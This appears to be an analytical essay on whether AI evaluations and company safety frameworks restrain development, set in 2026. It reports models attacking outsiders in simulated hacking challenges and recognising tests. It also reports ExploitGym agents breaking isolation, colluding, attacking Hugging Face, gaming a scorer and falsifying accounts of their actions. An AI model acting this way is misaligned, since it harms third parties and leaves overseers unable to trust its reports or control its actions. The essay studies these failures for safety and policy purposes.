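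Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models.

This is bad news for anyone who hopes to check alignment by questioning a model. It also supports MIRI's premise that training can shape what a model says without determining what it does. However, it doesn't show that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in "motivated reasoning" to finish its task, since its faulty arguments always favoured carrying on, but they lacked the information about its training to be sure.

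They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an attack on an outsider was possible but out of bounds.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
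| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The high scores reveal misalignment, at least in hacking challenges. UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and separately reported the model's tendency to carry out unsanctioned attacks in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). So propensity tests can find a problem early enough for a developer to act on it.

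The zero results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 don't show that either model is aligned. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising the test.

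Awareness can also make attack rates look too high. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would in the real world, so Astra's 32% attack rate could be an overestimate, although the attacks were still outside its instructions. The researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the original incident for this reason. If later models recognise simulations as often as Astra does, propensity tests will become harder to interpret as the models become more dangerous.

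The other large body of evidence from 2026 also came from a hacking test. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that unintentionally included some impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

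Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 full records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI had earlier said the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The change in explanation suggests that seeing what an AI did is not enough to know its motive.

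At least 96 of the records contained signs that an agent had falsified the account of its own actions. The falsifications METR found were small trials, but METR could not rule out larger ones it had missed. The agents had also worked out how to produce the codes used as proof of a successful hack without doing the hacking. They held back because they believed OpenAI would check how they had obtained the codes, but OpenAI had set up no such check. A capability score is a lower bound on ability only if the successes are genuine, and here the agents could have faked them.

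The investigation showed, better than a benchmark could have, that the agents had behaved in misaligned ways on a large scale. MIRI's argument depends on two further questions: how training produced this behavior, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation did not address either question because both were outside its agreed scope.

Earlier in the year, METR had reported that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks. It knew of none, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. How reassuring that is depends on how well a power-seeking AI would hide. In terms of odds,

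new odds of "not seeking power" = old odds × P(no sign, if it is not seeking power) / P(no sign, if it is).

If a power-seeking AI would nearly always stay hidden, a clean record is almost as likely from it as from a safe AI and so tells us almost nothing, which is roughly MIRI's position. If it would give itself away four times out of five, to pick an illustrative figure, the same record multiplies the odds that the AI is safe by five. The ExploitGym agents discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning, and the investigators found they had little interest in disguising it. For models like these, a clean record should be some evidence of safety. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a model that can tell when it is being watched and has decided to wait.

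## Do evaluations restrain AI development or reassure those who continue it?

Under a safety framework, a developer keeps building more powerful models until a test indicates danger. This puts the burden of proof on the people who fear harm, which matters mainly when a test result is ambiguous. In that case the developer continues, whereas under the default that Soares wants, it would hold off on building more powerful models.

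In his October 2023 MIRI post, Soares also imagined that the leading companies sound an alarm, announcing that they can't proceed safely, and that small research groups turn out to be close behind them. "What then?" he asked. He did not expect the problems to be easy to fix, so he wanted governments to have a plan before that happened.

Soares had been blunter a few weeks earlier. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, was about to fund better measurements of what language models can do, and worried that this might speed up AI development. Cotra (2023) reports in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* that she asked 47 experienced people in the field whether the funding would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way. Soares answered "No idea". He saw a good chance that evaluations would "provide a false sense of security" and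 miss the real issues, and he thought there might be nothing anyone could do even with good measurements. He could imagine evaluations helping people set sane limits on capabilities and check whether developers obeyed them, but wrote, "that's not how I expect evals to be used on the mainline", meaning in the most likely course of events.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, went ahead. Several benchmarks it paid for have since been used to test leading models before release, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*. That is a real use, but it doesn't enforce capability limits.

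An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, criticised evaluations more harshly on LessWrong. The adviser knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block, postpone or constrain a model. Evaluation groups, the adviser argued, draw money and attention away from the campaign for binding law, and they depend on the companies for access. Insiders had told the adviser that the groups would lose this access if they criticised the companies in public. The adviser thought it plausible that the whole project should stop, whereas MIRI's researchers want evaluations to continue.

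One commenter on the essay had a narrower worry. If an evaluator truthfully tells an official that a model can't cause some catastrophe yet, the official may become more complacent about the models that come next. An example with invented numbers shows how this could outweigh the good that alarms do. Suppose governments would restrict AI development with a probability of 20% if nobody ran any tests. Tests have a 10% chance of raising an alarm, which would increase that probability to 60%, while a clean result would reduce it to 10%. The overall probability of restrictions is then

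0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15,

which is less than 20%, although an alarm triples the chance of action. Restrictions that follow an alarm should at least be better aimed. But tests can be perfectly accurate and still make restrictions less likely overall.

### Agreeing before the alarm

Chris Painter's case for the frameworks starts from the dispute about when dangerous AI will arrive. People who think it is far away can accept a commitment of the form "if this capability, then that safeguard" because they give up nothing if they are right, and people who think it is close get an agreed response. In his 2025 talk, Painter added that the commitments had changed companies internally, because leaders who see that weak security could one day delay their next model hire more people to work on security.

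Painter thought it very likely that some companies would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a rival was crossing its own. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for this situation. A company that judged the risk from AI already intolerable, and believed that pausing would make it worse, could continue if it notified the authorities and argued for state intervention. This answers Soares's "what then?", but it leaves the problem to governments. Painter hoped governments would find it easier to impose rules that the companies had already written down and said they wanted everyone to follow.

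Paul Christiano defended the policies on similar grounds in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), where he estimated that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He thought it reasonable to complain that a company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible", and he warned that the name could give a false sense of security. He did not see voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, and would have had "significant reservations" about them if he had expected them to make regulation harder. METR likewise predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

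METR has also cautioned against reading too much into its own work. In its 2024 statement *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right to share its findings with outsiders, and nobody had formally agreed that those findings would influence a release. It also could not train GPT-4 further or test the version that OpenAI released.

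METR's access has improved since then. In June 2026, it published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out before the model's release. In March, it had reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR and two other organisations "employee-like access". Better access lets evaluators find more but does not give them the power to stop a release.

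### What the frameworks commit companies to

Christiano's prediction about regulation has partly come true. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. How much these fines restrain a developer therefore depends on how its framework is worded.

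AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly worded loosely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not entirely due to the science being young.

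Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and often left it unclear who would decide. Several measured their risk against their competitors', so if they all take more risk together, each can still say it meets its standard. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. Their results are good evidence that outsiders cannot hold most developers to a pause, but much weaker evidence about whether a given developer would pause.

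### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, the company with the highest score, also provides the clearest case of a weakened promise. It keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and several of those changes affect how strictly the company must act on test results.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic commits to pause if it can't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level |
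| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic extends the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops the commitment to pause and separates its own plans from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |

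When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy, it admitted to some lapses under version 1.0. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model try several times and taking the best attempt. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in the policy, because Anthropic's methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A month later, Barnett and Thiergart published their objections to relying on elicitation and buffers.

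Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the larger change. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company removed the clause requiring it to pause or delay training when a model's abilities outpaced its safety controls, which made pausing optional. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

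Anthropic (2026) explained that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Soares had hoped that evaluations would make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner, but here they did not make the need for even a smaller step obvious to anyone outside the company.

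Firstpost quotes Anthropic as also blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company thought it might be unable to meet its highest standards alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Soares had asked about a similar situation in 2023.

The earlier policy did have an effect. To comply with it, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, including software that blocks dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons, and found the cost reasonable. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own. The commitments therefore produced safeguards while these were affordable, but Anthropic dropped its promise to stop before keeping it became expensive.

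### Models that companies have held back

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a finished model because of how it behaved in tests, not because it was too capable. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due the following month. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported its actions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, attributes this account to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain.

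The decision counts against the idea that companies run tests only to reassure people. It also supports MIRI's distinction between capability and alignment, since a test of dangerous abilities would have given no reason to flag the model. But it does not refute the ControlAI adviser, whose charge was about outside evaluations, because these tests were OpenAI's own. The standard may not have been high, either. If OpenAI wanted the model to behave as well as its predecessor, the comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, which had often tried to attack outsiders in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

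Anthropic announced several delays at the end of that month. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the decision was proactive and that no incident had triggered it. He also disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse did not meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause on releases follows the logic of an if-then commitment, in which a more capable model must wait for a better safeguard, although by then no clause in Anthropic's policy required the company to wait.

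Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so fear of investors may be a weaker excuse than it sounds. But one morning's trading is little evidence of what a long halt would cost.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This leaves the burden of proof on showing that development is unsafe, which Soares objected to. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful operation can make the risk acceptable. Amodei does want the law to go further than voluntary policies. Of two ways to slow development, he prefers blocking the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist,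 with a federal body deciding when a pause is warranted.

### Limits tied to a capability measure

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The plan comes closer to what Soares wanted than the existing frameworks do, because a company would have to make its case before going further.

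The limits need a unit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/2 and then 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 over those two words, the same as if it had picked at random from four options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Calculating it takes little compute, and nobody has to design a hacking task or get a model to attempt one.

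Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and instead reward the model for completing difficult tasks. The model could then become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same.

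This is the problem Barnett and Thiergart describe with proxy tasks, on a larger scale. A company under commercial pressure will tend to find the abilities that a measure doesn't cover, and a binding limit would increase that pressure.

### What MIRI would do instead

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require a halt if evaluations show unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result. They think many of those assumptions currently have no good justification, so the rule would stop a lot of work that now goes ahead.

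A conservative red line sits well short of the point of danger. Capability tests are better suited to showing that a model has crossed such a line than to clearing a model for release, because they give only a lower bound on ability. If a model tests below the line, the margin between the line and the danger gives some protection against poor elicitation, but evaluators would still have to guess how much margin is enough.

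Soares also wanted independent actuaries to estimate the risk that each company creates. In theory, the company would then pay an insurance premium directly to the people it endangers. At Christiano's figure of 1%, the risk of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. If each life is valued at $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the premium would be $80 trillion, which no company could pay. The scheme would amount to a ban unless the actuaries estimated a far lower risk, which would require evidence about alignment as well as ability. Soares considered requiring companies to show that they understand how their models work before scaling up, but thought that regulators would find this too hard to judge.

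MIRI's main proposal is an international halt. Here the most important measurements would be of computing hardware. Soares asked governments to set limits on computing power, centralise and monitor chips, and stop the development of better ones. An inspector can estimate the computing power behind a training run without testing the model at all. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% efficiency for a million seconds (about 12 days), carry out

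1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁶ = 4 × 10²³ operations.

An AI can't lower this figure by underperforming on purpose. But better algorithms can make models more capable without more computing power, so governments would still need to test models under the limit and lower the limit when those models became too capable. Soares had said he could imagine roughly this role for evaluations.

Few governments are ready for a halt, so MIRI's researchers also propose an intermediate step. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and his colleague Aaron Scher call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally. Countries could build it before agreeing on when to use it. Capability tests would be much more useful if it existed, because an alarming result could then lead to a halt for both the company that ran the test and the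 rivals close behind it.

Christiano agreed in 2023 that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that included hardware would reduce the risk more than good company policies would. He doubted that governments would accept such a pause without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, which could push development to places with laxer rules and, if chip production continued, lead to faster catch-up growth later.
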